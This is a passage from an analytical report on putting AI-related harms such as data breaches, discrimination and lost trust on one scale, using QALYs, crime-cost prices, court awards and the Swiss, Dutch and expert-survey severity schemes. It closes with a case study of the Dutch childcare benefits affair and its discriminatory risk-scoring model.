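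A life-satisfaction survey can't detect a harm that people have got used to. HM Treasury says people do not adapt to unemployment, and assumes the same for loneliness without direct evidence. But people who have lived under surveillance for decades might rate their lives 8 out of 10 because they no longer expect anything better. The economist Amartya Sen made this objection to measuring welfare by satisfaction, and proposed looking at what people are able to do and be. Jenkins and Nericcio base their method for AI on that idea. It avoids the problem of adaptation, but doesn't put a price on the harm.

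### A data breach, step by step

The general calculation for a non-fatal harm is:

QALYs lost = people affected × share harmed × loss of quality × duration in years

Here is how it works for an imaginary data breach, with four assumptions:

- The breach exposes 1 million people.
- It distresses 10% of them.
- Their quality of life falls by 0.05.
- The distress lasts three months, or 0.25 years.

Multiplying these gives 1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 1,250 QALYs. If a typical death means losing 40 QALYs, the breach is equivalent to about 31 deaths.

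The 0.05 is plausible, since it falls between the weights for mild and moderate anxiety. The 40 is a little high for an American aged 40, who has 33.6 QALYs left on average. Using 33.6 would raise the answer to 37 deaths, and using the discounted figure of 19.5 would raise it to 64.

Duration is harder to pin down, because few researchers follow the victims of a breach for long. Changing that one assumption has a huge effect:

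| How long the distress lasts | QALYs lost | Equivalent deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 192 | 5 |
| Three months | 1,250 | 31 |
| One year | 5,000 | 125 |
| Two years | 10,000 | 250 |

The share harmed and the loss of quality are uncertain too. If each of the three inputs could be three times too high or too low, the estimate could range from 1 death to about 840.

The 10% must also be compared with a baseline. If 6% of similar people are anxious anyway, the breach accounts for only 4 percentage points, or the equivalent of about 12 deaths. And the calculation gives no weight to the other 900,000 people. Like the tenant whose landlord secretly filmed him, they may have lost privacy without feeling worse.

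Converting the result into money adds more uncertainty. The 1,250 QALYs are worth £87.5 million at the British price of £70,000 per QALY, and about $908 million at the US health department's central price. The department's low and high estimates give $424 million and $1.4 billion.

### How the Home Office prices distress

The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, uses almost the same calculation to estimate the cost of crime. For each type of injury or emotional harm, it multiplies:

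likelihood × loss of quality × duration × value of a healthy year

Suppose 30% of fraud victims become anxious, and their anxiety reduces their quality of life by 10% for a month. The average cost per victim is 0.30 × 0.10 × 1/12 × £70,000 = £175. Those inputs are invented, but Cornwell and Watkins apply the method to real survey data for England and Wales. They estimate the emotional harm to individual victims of fraud at £1.9 billion in the year to March 2024, or about £600 per fraud. The fraudsters took £3.2 billion from those victims, so counting only the stolen money would miss a large part of the damage.

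The £1.9 billion is probably too low. It covers only fear, depression and anxiety, because the Home Office had no data for pricing other emotional harms. The durations come from research published in 2005. The total also doesn't separate out harm involving AI, since a scam with a cloned voice is counted with all other fraud.

In *Economic and social costs of crime 2019 to 2020*, Haslam, Acres and colleagues (2026) put a price on the physical and emotional harm of crimes other than homicide. Dividing the homicide figure by the figure for another crime gives the number of those crimes whose harm is valued the same as that of one homicide.

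| Crime | Physical and emotional harm per crime | Number equal to one homicide |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | £2,247,260 | 1 |
| Rape | £26,340 | 85 |
| Violence with injury | £9,060 | 248 |
| Fraud | £360 | 6,242 |
| Cybercrime | £270 | 8,323 |

Cybercrime here means computer viruses and unauthorised access to personal information, so it is the closest match to the imaginary breach. At £270 per person, the breach would cost £270 million, about three times the earlier estimate. But the Home Office's figure comes from people who said in a survey that they had been victims, whereas many people affected by a data breach never hear about it.

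These prices are averages over all crimes, including unreported ones, so an assessor also has to multiply them by the total number of crimes. The authorities recorded only about one cybercrime in 33, so multiplying £270 by the recorded number would miss about 97% of the harm.

Haslam and colleagues try to avoid double counting. For example, they leave out insurance payouts because they have already counted the victim's loss. But the Home Office also uses the loss of quality of life to estimate how much less productive victims are at work. Distress and lost productivity are different losses, so counting both is reasonable, but any error in the estimate of distress affects the total twice.

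For comparisons with deaths, the harm to victims is a better guide than the total cost of a crime, because the total can change when the harm does not. The Home Office's *Economic and social cost of crime* update raised the total for a homicide from £3.3 million to £3.8 million entirely because of a new estimate of police costs.

### Asking people what privacy and democracy are worth

Distress is only part of the harm from an invasion of privacy. Researchers have tried to price privacy itself, and the results depend heavily on how they ask. Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein reported in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* (2019) that the median American would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private, but would demand $80 a month to give up that privacy. For a million people over a year, those amounts come to $60 million and $960 million.

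The gap also appears when people make real choices. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein gave shoppers gift cards. Some got a $10 card that kept their purchases anonymous, and about 52% kept it when offered a $12 card that linked purchases to their names. Others started with the $12 card, and only about 10% swapped it for the anonymous one. Both groups faced the same choice between $2 and anonymity, but people valued anonymity much more if they already had it.

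People can rationally demand more to accept a loss than they would pay to avoid it, because they can't pay more than they have. Under HM Treasury's formulas, someone earning £30,673 would pay up to about £12,300 to avoid losing one point of life satisfaction for a year, but would need about £20,400 in compensation to accept the loss. For a three-point loss, the amounts are £24,000 and £111,000. For a loss of a hundredth of a point, they differ by less than £1. Limited income therefore can't explain why people would pay $5 for privacy but demand $80 to give it up.

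An assessor has to choose between the compensation people would accept for losing privacy and the amount they would pay to keep it, and the choice depends on who was entitled to the data. HM Treasury generally prefers compensation, on the grounds that people have a right to their existing situation. That seems correct when a company takes data without permission. Using willingness to pay assumes that people must buy their privacy, which makes the harm look smaller.

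Willingness to pay also gives richer people more influence over the result. Suppose people on half the median income would pay £20 for a privacy protection, while people on one and a half times the median would pay £60. HM Treasury suggests weighting money by (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3. The poorer group's £20 then counts as £49 and the richer group's £60 as £35, so the poorer group's value is now the higher of the two. The Treasury also considers surveys of willingness to pay unreliable, and recommends using them only when there is no good evidence from what people actually do.

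Democracy is even harder to price, because nobody buys or sells it. In *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes* (2023), Alicia Adserà, Andreu Arenas and Carles Boix asked people in Brazil, France and the United States to choose between imaginary societies. These differed in features such as personal income, inequality, public health insurance and whether the country held free elections. On average, people would have needed at least three times their income to accept living without democracy.

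That is good evidence that people in these countries care a great deal about democracy, but it is much less useful as a price. No government could pay the compensation, because tripling everyone's income would take an extra sum equal to twice the country's total income. The choice was also between having democracy and losing it, whereas AI is more likely to weaken a democracy than to abolish it. If a deepfake campaign lowered a country's democracy score by 0.01, there is no reason to think citizens would demand exactly 1% of the compensation. They might care much less about the first small losses than about the last. And like answers about life satisfaction, people's choices may reflect what they are used to, so citizens who have never voted in a free election might demand less for giving one up.

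### Court awards as prices

Courts put prices on some of these harms too. In *Bindl v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court awarded a German man €400 because a European Commission website had sent his IP address to Meta in the United States without proper safeguards. At that rate, damages for a breach affecting a million people would total €400 million.

But he had asked for exactly €400, so the award reflects his claim as well as the court's view of the harm. The award also covers one fairly minor disclosure, so it is a poor guide to the harm from other kinds of data.

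British employment tribunals have a more systematic scale, the Vento bands, which they use to compensate victims of discrimination for injured feelings. For claims brought in the year from April 2025, the bands were:

| Band | Award | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | £1,200–£12,100 | An isolated or less serious act |
| Middle | £12,100–£36,400 | A serious case that doesn't merit the upper band |
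| Upper | £36,400–£60,700 | A long campaign of harassment |

Only exceptional cases receive higher awards. At £70,000 per healthy year, an award of £12,100 is worth about two months of full health. The bands give an assessor a better basis than guesswork for valuing distress, such as that of an applicant who learns that an AI system rejected her because of her race.

The awards are still a poor average for everyone who suffers discrimination. They go only to people who discovered it, sued and won, who were probably hurt more than most. Multiplying a typical award by the number of applicants a biased system wrongly refused would count injured feelings for people who never found out. Settlements are even worse evidence. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000, or $10,000 for each hour he spent in custody, but the city was also paying to avoid a trial.

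Adding a tribunal's award for injured feelings to a loss of QALYs counts much of the same distress twice, so an assessor should use one or the other. Tribunals compensate for lost earnings separately, so the assessor can add those to either measure.

### Counting deaths caused by lost trust or democracy

The remaining way to put a loss of trust on the same scale as deaths is to estimate how many deaths it causes. Suppose a scandal over a hospital's AI system makes 50,000 people distrust doctors. If 10% of them stop seeking care, and this raises their annual risk of dying by 1 in 1,000, the scandal causes five deaths a year. If each of those three numbers could be half or twice as large, the estimate ranges from less than one death a year to 40.

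Some of the best evidence for such a chain comes from the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker's *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men* (2018) found that after the press exposed the study in 1972, older Black men came to trust doctors less, used health care less and died sooner, especially if they lived near Tuskegee. It estimated that the revelation cut Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.5 years. Comparing people at different distances from Tuskegee makes the result fairly convincing, although something else could have harmed Black men in that region at the same time.

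Comparisons between countries provide weaker evidence. Thomas Bollyky and colleagues (2022) found that countries with more trust in government had fewer Covid-19 infections. They calculated that raising trust everywhere to at least Denmark's level might have prevented about 13% of infections worldwide, if the relationship was causal. It may not be, because competent governments could earn more trust and also handle epidemics better.

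The evidence on democracy has the same problem. Bollyky and colleagues (2019) studied 170 countries and found that adult life expectancy, excluding deaths from HIV, was about 3% higher ten years after a country became democratic. Michael Ross, however, had argued in *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (2006) that earlier studies left out autocracies with good health records because their data were missing. After correcting for this, he found that democracy had little or no effect on infant and child mortality.

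Even a perfect estimate would capture only part of the harm. If a country lost its free elections and nobody died as a result, this method would value the loss at zero. It can also lead to double counting. If a person dies after avoiding doctors, an assessor who includes that death in the count of deaths shouldn't include it again in the value of lost trust.

### Working backwards when there is no good price

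Leaving out a monetary value can be as misleading as inventing one. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a monetary value on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles, because the estimates were too uncertain. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) points out that this effectively gave those health effects no monetary value in the agency's analysis.

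HM Treasury recommends an alternative called a switching value, which is how much an unpriced benefit would have to be worth to justify a proposal. Suppose better security would cost £20 million and would certainly prevent the imaginary breach, which would otherwise distress 100,000 people. The security is worth buying if sparing someone three months of distress is worth at least £200. Most people would probably agree that it is, so nobody needs to settle whether the right price is £500 or £5,000. But if the breach had only a 5% chance of happening, the switching value would be £4,000 per person, and the decision would depend on which of those prices was right.

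## Combining different harms into one score

A single AI failure can kill people, expose private data and make citizens distrust their government. To rank it against other dangers, an assessor has to combine those harms or compare each one separately. A recent survey of AI experts used one severity scale for every kind of harm, Switzerland's national risk analysis converts each harm into money, and the Dutch national risk assessment has used weighted points.

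### One severity scale for everything

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. In three rounds in late 2025, each expert divided 100 points among five grades of harm, according to how likely they thought each grade was over the next five years. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

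The grades cover ten kinds of harm, including these four:

| Grade | Deaths | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, minor | None, but some serious injuries | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| 3, substantial | 1–99 | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
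| 4, severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or worse |
| 5, catastrophic | Over 1 million | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse | Global loss of privacy |

If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest grade that applied, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey.

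The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, assuming no new safeguards. The average was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for concentration of power and 12.8% for false information. With cost-effective safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

These figures count a $100 billion loss or a global loss of privacy as catastrophic, as well as a million deaths, so they are not estimates of the chance of a million deaths alone. The figures may also be too high. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do.

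The survey also reports an average grade for each risk, which hides some large differences. Dangerous capabilities averaged 3.49 and false information 3.44, although the experts thought dangerous capabilities were much more likely to be catastrophic.

### Are the grades equivalent?

Using the highest grade makes sense only if each grade is about equally bad for every kind of harm. Mylius, whose severity scales the survey adapted, never claimed that the grades were equivalent across harms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that theirs might not be, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in could be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

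Financial loss seems out of line in the other direction. At the US health department's figure of $14.1 million per death, a loss of $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,100 deaths, far short of a million. The original threshold was even lower, at $10 billion. The researchers raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that each year, but the change left a loss of $50 billion without a grade.

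The privacy grades have an awkward boundary at 1 million people. The imaginary breach, which affects exactly 1 million, gets a 3, the same grade as 1–99 deaths. That fits the earlier estimate that the breach was equivalent to about 31 deaths. With one more victim, it would get a 4, the same grade as hundreds of thousands of deaths.

Both events that opened the discussion of AI harm would probably get a 3. The Ford crashes killed three people, and the Grok images fit the rubric's description of targeted harassment affecting thousands. But the crashes would still have got a 3 if they had killed 99 people, so the shared grade is poor evidence that the events were equally bad.

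Taking the highest grade avoids counting the same harm twice, but it ignores all the other grades. An event that is severe for privacy alone gets the same grade as one that is severe for privacy, democracy and human life.

### Converting everything into money

Switzerland's method can add harms up. The Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) describes how officials compare dangers such as earthquakes, power shortages and cyberattacks:

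1. They write a scenario for each danger, serious enough to matter nationally.
2. Between six and 25 experts meet to estimate the damage on 12 indicators, leaving out harm that would have happened anyway.
3. Officials convert each estimate into Swiss francs.
4. They add up the results.

Each death costs CHF 7.4 million, and each life-threatening injury CHF 500,000. A day without an essential such as drinking water costs CHF 500 per person, and damage to a square kilometre of ecosystem costs CHF 330,000 a year.

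Four indicators have no natural unit, including "loss of public confidence in government". For these, the experts choose from up to eight classes of severity, and officials assign the value of the matching class of asset loss. These are five of the classes for lost confidence:

| Class | Loss of confidence | Value (CHF) | Typical number of deaths in the same class | Deaths with the same value at CHF 7.4 million each |
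|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A few days, with very critical media coverage | 27 million | 5.5 | 4 |
| A4 | Up to several weeks, with large demonstrations | 870 million | 170 | 118 |
| A5 | Several weeks, with isolated mass demonstrations or even strikes | 2.7 billion | 550 | 365 |
| A6 | Several weeks, with mass demonstrations nationwide and long strikes | 8.7 billion | 1,700 | 1,180 |
| A8 | Lasting and perhaps irreversible, with vigilante groups forming | 87 billion | 17,000 | 11,800 |

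The two columns of deaths differ because the Office splits the price of a death into two parts. It uses CHF 5 million per death to set the fatality classes, which keeps them consistent with earlier editions. At that price, 550 deaths cost about CHF 2.7 billion, so they belong in A5. The other CHF 2.4 million per death covers lost work and consumer spending, and the Office adds it directly to the total. In that total, 550 deaths therefore cost CHF 4.1 billion, and 365 deaths are enough to match an A5 loss of confidence.

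The Federal Office for Civil Protection priced lost confidence in government by lining up two sets of classes, without asking Swiss people how much they value that confidence. Yet it describes its prices as roughly what society would pay to avoid the damage.

That choice can largely determine the result. Suppose the failure of an AI system that routes emergency calls causes 20 deaths and CHF 300 million of other damage.

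| Class of lost confidence | Total damage (CHF) | Share due to lost confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A4 | 1.3 billion | 66% |
| A5 | 3.1 billion | 86% |
| A6 | 9.1 billion | 95% |

Moving lost confidence up one class, from A5 to A6, adds CHF 6 billion, while another 20 deaths would add only CHF 148 million. Yet the two classes differ mainly in how widespread the protests are and how long the strikes last.

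Protests are also a questionable sign of harm. A government that frightened people out of demonstrating might appear to have lost less confidence.

The method has no indicator for privacy, discrimination or fair elections. A breach affecting 2 million people would count only through effects such as mental illness, financial losses and lost confidence in the government. If its only effect was an A2 loss of confidence, the method would value it at CHF 87 million, equivalent to about 12 deaths. The Delphi scale gives the same breach the same grade as 100,000 deaths.

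### Weighted points

The *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022*, by ANV, a network of research institutes and intelligence services, grades more than 60 scenarios on 18 criteria. It uses grades from A (limited) to E (catastrophic), which avoids putting a monetary value on democracy. For deaths, A means fewer than 10, C means 100 to 1,000 and E means more than 10,000.

Violation of the democratic system is a separate criterion. Experts consider five elements: political representation, public administration, public order and security, independent courts, and constitutional rights. The grade rises with the number of elements affected and the extent and duration of the damage. This is more informative than counting demonstrations because it shows which elements have stopped working.

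An earlier manual by van der Horst, Pruyt and colleagues (2012), *Working with scenarios, risk assessment and capabilities*, explains how the network combined the grades at that time. It used ten criteria, and each grade was worth three times the one below:

A = 1, B = 3, C = 9, D = 27, E = 81

The general formula for a weighted score is:

total = sum of (weight × points) over all criteria

The ten criteria had equal weights, so scenarios were ranked by the sum of their points. A scenario with a D for deaths and a C for violating the democratic system would get 36 points.

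The points do not rise as fast as the number of deaths. In the 2022 classes, each grade covers about ten times as many deaths as the one below. With the 2012 points, one disaster that killed 5,000 people would get 27 points for deaths, while ten disasters that each killed 500 would get 90 in total, more than three times as many points for the same number of deaths.

Because the scale and weights were a choice, van der Horst and colleagues required sensitivity tests, which check how much the results change under different assumptions. Analysts recalculated the totals with:

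- the experts' lowest and highest plausible grades
- four other sets of weights
- equal weights for the five national interests that the criteria belonged to, instead of for the ten criteria
- points that rose in equal steps (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) or tenfold (1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000).

If a scenario stays near the top in every test, its high rank doesn't depend on any one of these choices. But the tests cover only the alternatives that someone thought to include, and they can't show which weights are right.

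### When the ranking flips

*How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?* (2013), by the psychologist Charles Vlek, evaluates the method using decision theory. One way to test a ranking is to change the scale and see whether the order stays the same. Suppose an explosion gets a D for deaths, and a disinformation campaign gets a C for violating the democratic system and another C for social unrest. Neither gets points for anything else.

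| How points rise from grade to grade | Explosion | Disinformation campaign | Ranked worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 27 | 18 | Explosion |
| In equal steps | 4 | 6 | Disinformation campaign |
| Tenfold | 1,000 | 200 | Explosion |

The two events swap places although nothing about them has changed. Changing the weights can also reverse their order. On the threefold scale, the campaign becomes the worse event if democracy and unrest each get more than 1.5 times the weight of deaths.

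Decision theorists often use "rank reversal" more narrowly, to mean that adding or removing one option changes the order of two others. This can happen when an assessor scores each type of harm relative to the worst event on the list. An event then scores 1 for deaths if it caused the most deaths on the list, and the same applies to the number of people exposed in a data breach.

| Event | Deaths | People exposed | Total without event R | Total with event R |
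|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 1 million | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 |
| Q | 40 | 2 million | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 |
| R | 400 | None | Not on the list | 1 + 0 = 1 |

P is worse than Q until someone adds R to the list. Compared with R, 100 deaths score lower, so P's total falls by half and Q becomes the worst of all. A decision about P and Q should not depend on whether R is on the list. The Swiss and Dutch methods avoid this problem because they fix their classes and prices in advance. A new index of AI harm should do the same.

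### Counting linked harms twice

The disinformation campaign's score may also count one loss twice. In the 2012 manual, widespread distrust of politicians can be a sign that the democratic system is impaired, and loss of trust in the government is an indicator of social unrest. If both Cs came from the same distrust, the campaign should get only one of them. It would then have 3 points on the scale with equal steps, compared with the explosion's 4, and the explosion would be worse on all three scales.

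The Swiss method has several rules to prevent double counting. People who die of their injuries count as deaths but not as casualties. If a drought cuts off drinking water, the loss counts as a supply disruption, not as damage to the ecosystem. A strike can still raise the total in two ways, as lost output and as a sign of lost confidence. That is reasonable if the value of confidence is meant to cover something other than the cost of strikes, but the class descriptions don't make clear whether it is.

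Taking the highest grade prevents double counting within a single Delphi rating, but not between risks. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so adding the two probabilities of catastrophe would count that danger twice.

A useful way to check whether two harms are separate losses is to ask whether one would still be a loss if the other had not occurred. If a data breach leads to fraud, the victims' stolen money and their distress are different losses, since a refund would not undo months of worry. But distress and lower life satisfaction are largely the same loss measured in two ways.

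### Keeping the harms separate

An assessor can also leave the harms uncombined and report a profile, which is a list of separate scores. Suppose a hospital is choosing between three AI systems for deciding which patients to treat first, and expects them to cause the following harm each year:

| | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Patients wrongly refused treatment | 40 | 90 | 95 |
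| Patients whose records leak | 10,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 |

The hospital can reject Z without weights because it is the worst on every row. Choosing between X and Y is harder because Y would prevent one death a year but would wrongly refuse 50 more patients and leak 40,000 more records.

The profile shows what the hospital has to decide. If it values preventing a death at $14.1 million and avoiding a wrongful refusal at $10,000, Y is better unless a leak does more than about $340 of harm per patient. That $340 is a switching value, the point at which the better option changes, so the managers only need to agree on whether the harm is above or below it. A single total would have hidden this question, because one of its weights would already have set the harm of a leak.

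Both national assessments report profiles too. Switzerland publishes a diagram of each scenario's damage on the 12 indicators, and the Dutch network, ANV, publishes the grades for each criterion. It also considers society to be disrupted if the harm to even one national interest is graded C or higher. Because this rule doesn't use a total, a low death toll can't cancel out serious damage to democracy.

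The best argument for a total is that people will weigh the harms anyway. A minister who reads 18 grades may count the Ds and Es, which implicitly gives every criterion equal weight. With a published total, others can at least check the weights. But publishing only the total is worse than publishing only the profile of grades, because readers can't tell whether a high score means many deaths or a large loss of confidence. Assessors should publish both, along with the weights at which the ranking would change.

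### Who should choose the weights

Experts are the right people to estimate how many records a system will leak, but their expertise doesn't help them judge how many leaks are as bad as a death. In the Delphi survey, the researchers set the grades and tested them on six experts before the main survey. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate study to reach agreement on a better scale. That would improve consistency, but a panel of AI specialists, mostly from Europe and North America, would still be making moral judgements for everyone else.

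About 68% of the experts involved in Switzerland's latest analysis work in the public sector, and their tasks include grading the loss of confidence in the government. They may know a lot about public confidence, but they also have an interest in how serious its loss appears. The Federal Office for Civil Protection also counts the loss of an essential service ten times as heavily as the loss of a "very important" one, and acknowledges that there is no scientific basis for this.

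Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because each harm's weight then depends on how someone divides the list. With the ten criteria of 2012, deaths and economic costs each had 10% of the total weight. If the five national interests had been weighted equally instead, deaths would have had 6.7%, because they shared an interest with two other criteria, and economic costs would have had 20%. If the 18 criteria of 2022 had equal weights, deaths would have 5.6%, without anyone having decided that they matter less.

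Another option is to base the weights on the public's values. The Dutch network's four alternative sets of weights were originally supposed to reflect the range of values in Dutch society, but the justice ministry's research centre could not confirm that they did. Even with accurate surveys, it would be unclear whose answers should count. Most people are unlikely to suffer racial discrimination in a country where minorities are small, so averaging everyone's weights could undervalue it.

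Elected representatives have the best claim to set the weights for public decisions, because voters can remove them. But a government might give little weight to lost trust in itself, so parliament is a better choice than ministers. Parliament should hear from the people most likely to be harmed, and it should fix the weights before anyone scores the scenarios. Otherwise, officials could choose weights that produce the result they want.

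## One case measured four ways: the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, or made them repay childcare benefits they were entitled to. It used a risk-scoring model to pick out some of them. The affair involved discrimination, debt, distress and lost trust, so it is a good test of how far the methods agree.

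### What happened

The benefit covered most of poorer parents' childcare costs. The tax authority paid it in advance and checked claims afterwards. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score claims for the risk of error. Officials then checked the highest-scoring claims by hand without knowing why the model had flagged them, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

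One of the model's inputs was whether the claimant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that officials had used nationality outside the model when looking for organised fraud, and that the tax authority had needlessly kept records of 1.4 million Dutch citizens' second nationalities.

Most of the damage came after a claim was flagged. The tax authority read the law as all or nothing, and the highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. If a parent had childcare costs of €10,000, received €9,000 in benefits, and could prove paying only €500 of the remaining €1,000, the tax authority could reclaim the whole €9,000. It also refused repayment plans to parents it labelled as deliberately or grossly at fault.

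A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed legislators and judges as well as officials. The government resigned in January 2021, two months before an election in which the prime minister's party again won the most seats.

The finance ministry's progress report counts 43,753 recognised victims among 69,577 applicants by the end of 2025 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen*, 2026). In June 2026, however, the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation wrongly. The minister responsible rejected this claim because the tax authority's records show only that it sent a standard letter, not whether or how a parent replied (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*,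 2026). She also refused to reassess the cases, so the dispute will probably remain unresolved.

Many victims fell deep into debt. By early 2026 public bodies had written off €1.06 billion, and a state-funded scheme had paid private creditors an average of €13,921 for each of 15,502 parents, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to MPs. Another 242 parents used an emergency procedure to prevent eviction or the seizure of their property.

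Youth protection services also took about 2,000 children of recognised victims into care between 2015 and mid-2022. Statistics Netherlands compared these families with similar ones and found no clear evidence that the affair had made such measures more likely. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how many children were taken into care because of the affair, though the affair may have been decisive in some cases.

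### How much of the harm the model caused

No inquiry has published a figure for the model's share of cases, so any number is an assumption. The compensation scheme covers 15 years, and the model was in use for the last seven. If cases were spread evenly over the period and the model started every case from 2013 onwards, its share would be 7 ÷ 15, or 47%, which is a rough upper limit. Investigators also found many families by targeting childcare providers, which lowers the share, but it could be higher if cases were concentrated in the later years.

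The lowest estimate of how many additional families the model harmed is close to zero. Without the model, officials would probably have chosen other claims to check and applied the same repayment rule to them. About as many families might have suffered, though fewer of them would have been foreign nationals.

A reasonable range for the model's share is therefore from near zero to about half. The calculations below first measure the whole affair, then show how large that share must be for the model's part to outweigh the accident.

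### The comparison and its assumptions

The accident kills ten people and does no other damage. These are the inputs for the affair:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Families harmed | 43,753 | Official count |
| People counted per family | 1 | Assumption |
| Benefits wrongly reclaimed or withheld | €20,000 per family | Assumption |
| Share of victims with lasting distress | 70% | Assumption |
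| Loss of quality of life | 0.05 | Assumption, as for the imaginary data breach |
| Duration of distress | 5 years | Assumption |
| Healthy years lost per death | 40 | Assumption, as for the imaginary data breach |
| Value of preventing a death | CHF 7.4 million | Swiss national risk analysis |
| Exchange rates | €1 = CHF 1 = $1.15 | Assumption, rounded |

### A grade on the expert survey's scale

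On the severity scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts, the affair's financial damage of 43,753 × €20,000 = €875 million, or about $1 billion, gets a 4, "severe". Discrimination gets a 3, the level for "widespread to institutionalized discrimination". Rights violations also get a 3 if they affected thousands of people, but could get a 4 if counting partners and children raises the number to hundreds of thousands. The affair gets a 4 overall because the highest grade counts.

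The accident gets a 3, the grade for 1–99 deaths, so the affair is one grade worse. It would still get a 4 if the average loss were €2,000 rather than €20,000.

### Compensation paid

By the end of 2025 the government had paid just over €1.7 billion in basic compensation. At €7.4 million per death, that equals about 230 deaths.

This measures what the government decided to pay, which can differ widely from the harm. Each victim gets at least €30,000, and about 60% got no more than that in the main assessment. If NRC is right that 20,000 parents shouldn't have received compensation, at least €600 million went to them, and the remaining €1.1 billion equals about 149 deaths.

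The payments for distress, however, are low. The formula allows €500 for each half-year that the problems lasted, or €1,000 a year. If a year in full health is valued at £70,000, as in Britain, losing 5% of full health would be worth about €4,000 a year. The €30,000 minimum makes up the difference for many families, but it doesn't depend on how much they suffered.

Basic compensation also leaves out losses such as lost income. More than 1,700 parents have settled claims for these losses through an independent foundation, for an average of over €76,000. The government expects about 26,000 applications for further damages. If all of them led to payments of that size, they would add nearly €2 billion and bring the total to the equivalent of about 500 deaths. But the early settlements may not be typical.

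The cost of the whole recovery operation, which includes staff and administration, is an even worse measure. It had reached €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, and the budget was approaching €12 billion in October 2026, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that finishing a year late would cost about €200 million more. Slower compensation would thus make the affair look worse because running the scheme would cost more, regardless of how the delay affected families.

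Comparing compensation with the value of a statistical life also mixes two different measures. Dutch law sets bereavement payments at €12,500–€20,000 per close relative. If each of the ten people killed left four such relatives, those payments would total at most €800,000, plus any lost financial support. Comparing compensation in both cases would therefore make the affair look thousands of times worse than the accident, mainly because the law sets bereavement payments so low.

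### Years of healthy life

The loss of healthy life, in QALYs, is:

43,753 × 0.70 × 0.05 × 5 = 7,657 QALYs

Dividing by 40 gives about 191 deaths. The loss from the accident is 400 QALYs. Including bereavement would hardly change that, since 40 relatives who each lost 0.1 QALYs a year for two years would add only 8.

The estimate for the affair could easily be too low because it counts only one person per family. Adding one equally distressed partner or child per family would double it. There is some evidence for including them. Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026) reports that an independent examination concluded the affair had caused psychological harm to two parents from Nijverdal and their children. Their lawyer said it was the first time anyone had established such a link in a civil case. One family is too few to tell how common the harm was, so the 70% remains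 a guess.

If only the duration changed, the distress would have to have lasted about three months instead of five years for the total to fall to ten deaths. That is hard to believe of people who spent years in debt. But several cautious assumptions together bring the total almost as low. With 23,753 families, 30% of them distressed, a loss of 0.03 and a duration of two years, the total falls to 428 QALYs, equivalent to about 11 deaths.

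### Swiss damage classes

Under the method of the Federal Office for Civil Protection, mental illness counts as a casualty. A minor case, which may need outpatient treatment, has a weight of 0.003 and a serious one, which needs inpatient care, has 0.1. If all the distressed parents were minor cases, the damage would be:

43,753 × 0.70 × 0.003 × CHF 500,000 = CHF 46 million

That is equivalent to six deaths, compared with 191 when the same people's distress is measured in QALYs. The Swiss weights don't depend on how long an illness lasts, so five years of anxiety counts the same as a few weeks.

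The financial loss depends on whether it is counted for the families or for the country as a whole. The families lost €875 million, but for the country this was a transfer from parents to the state. The Swiss method allows either perspective, so the figure could be CHF 875 million or zero.

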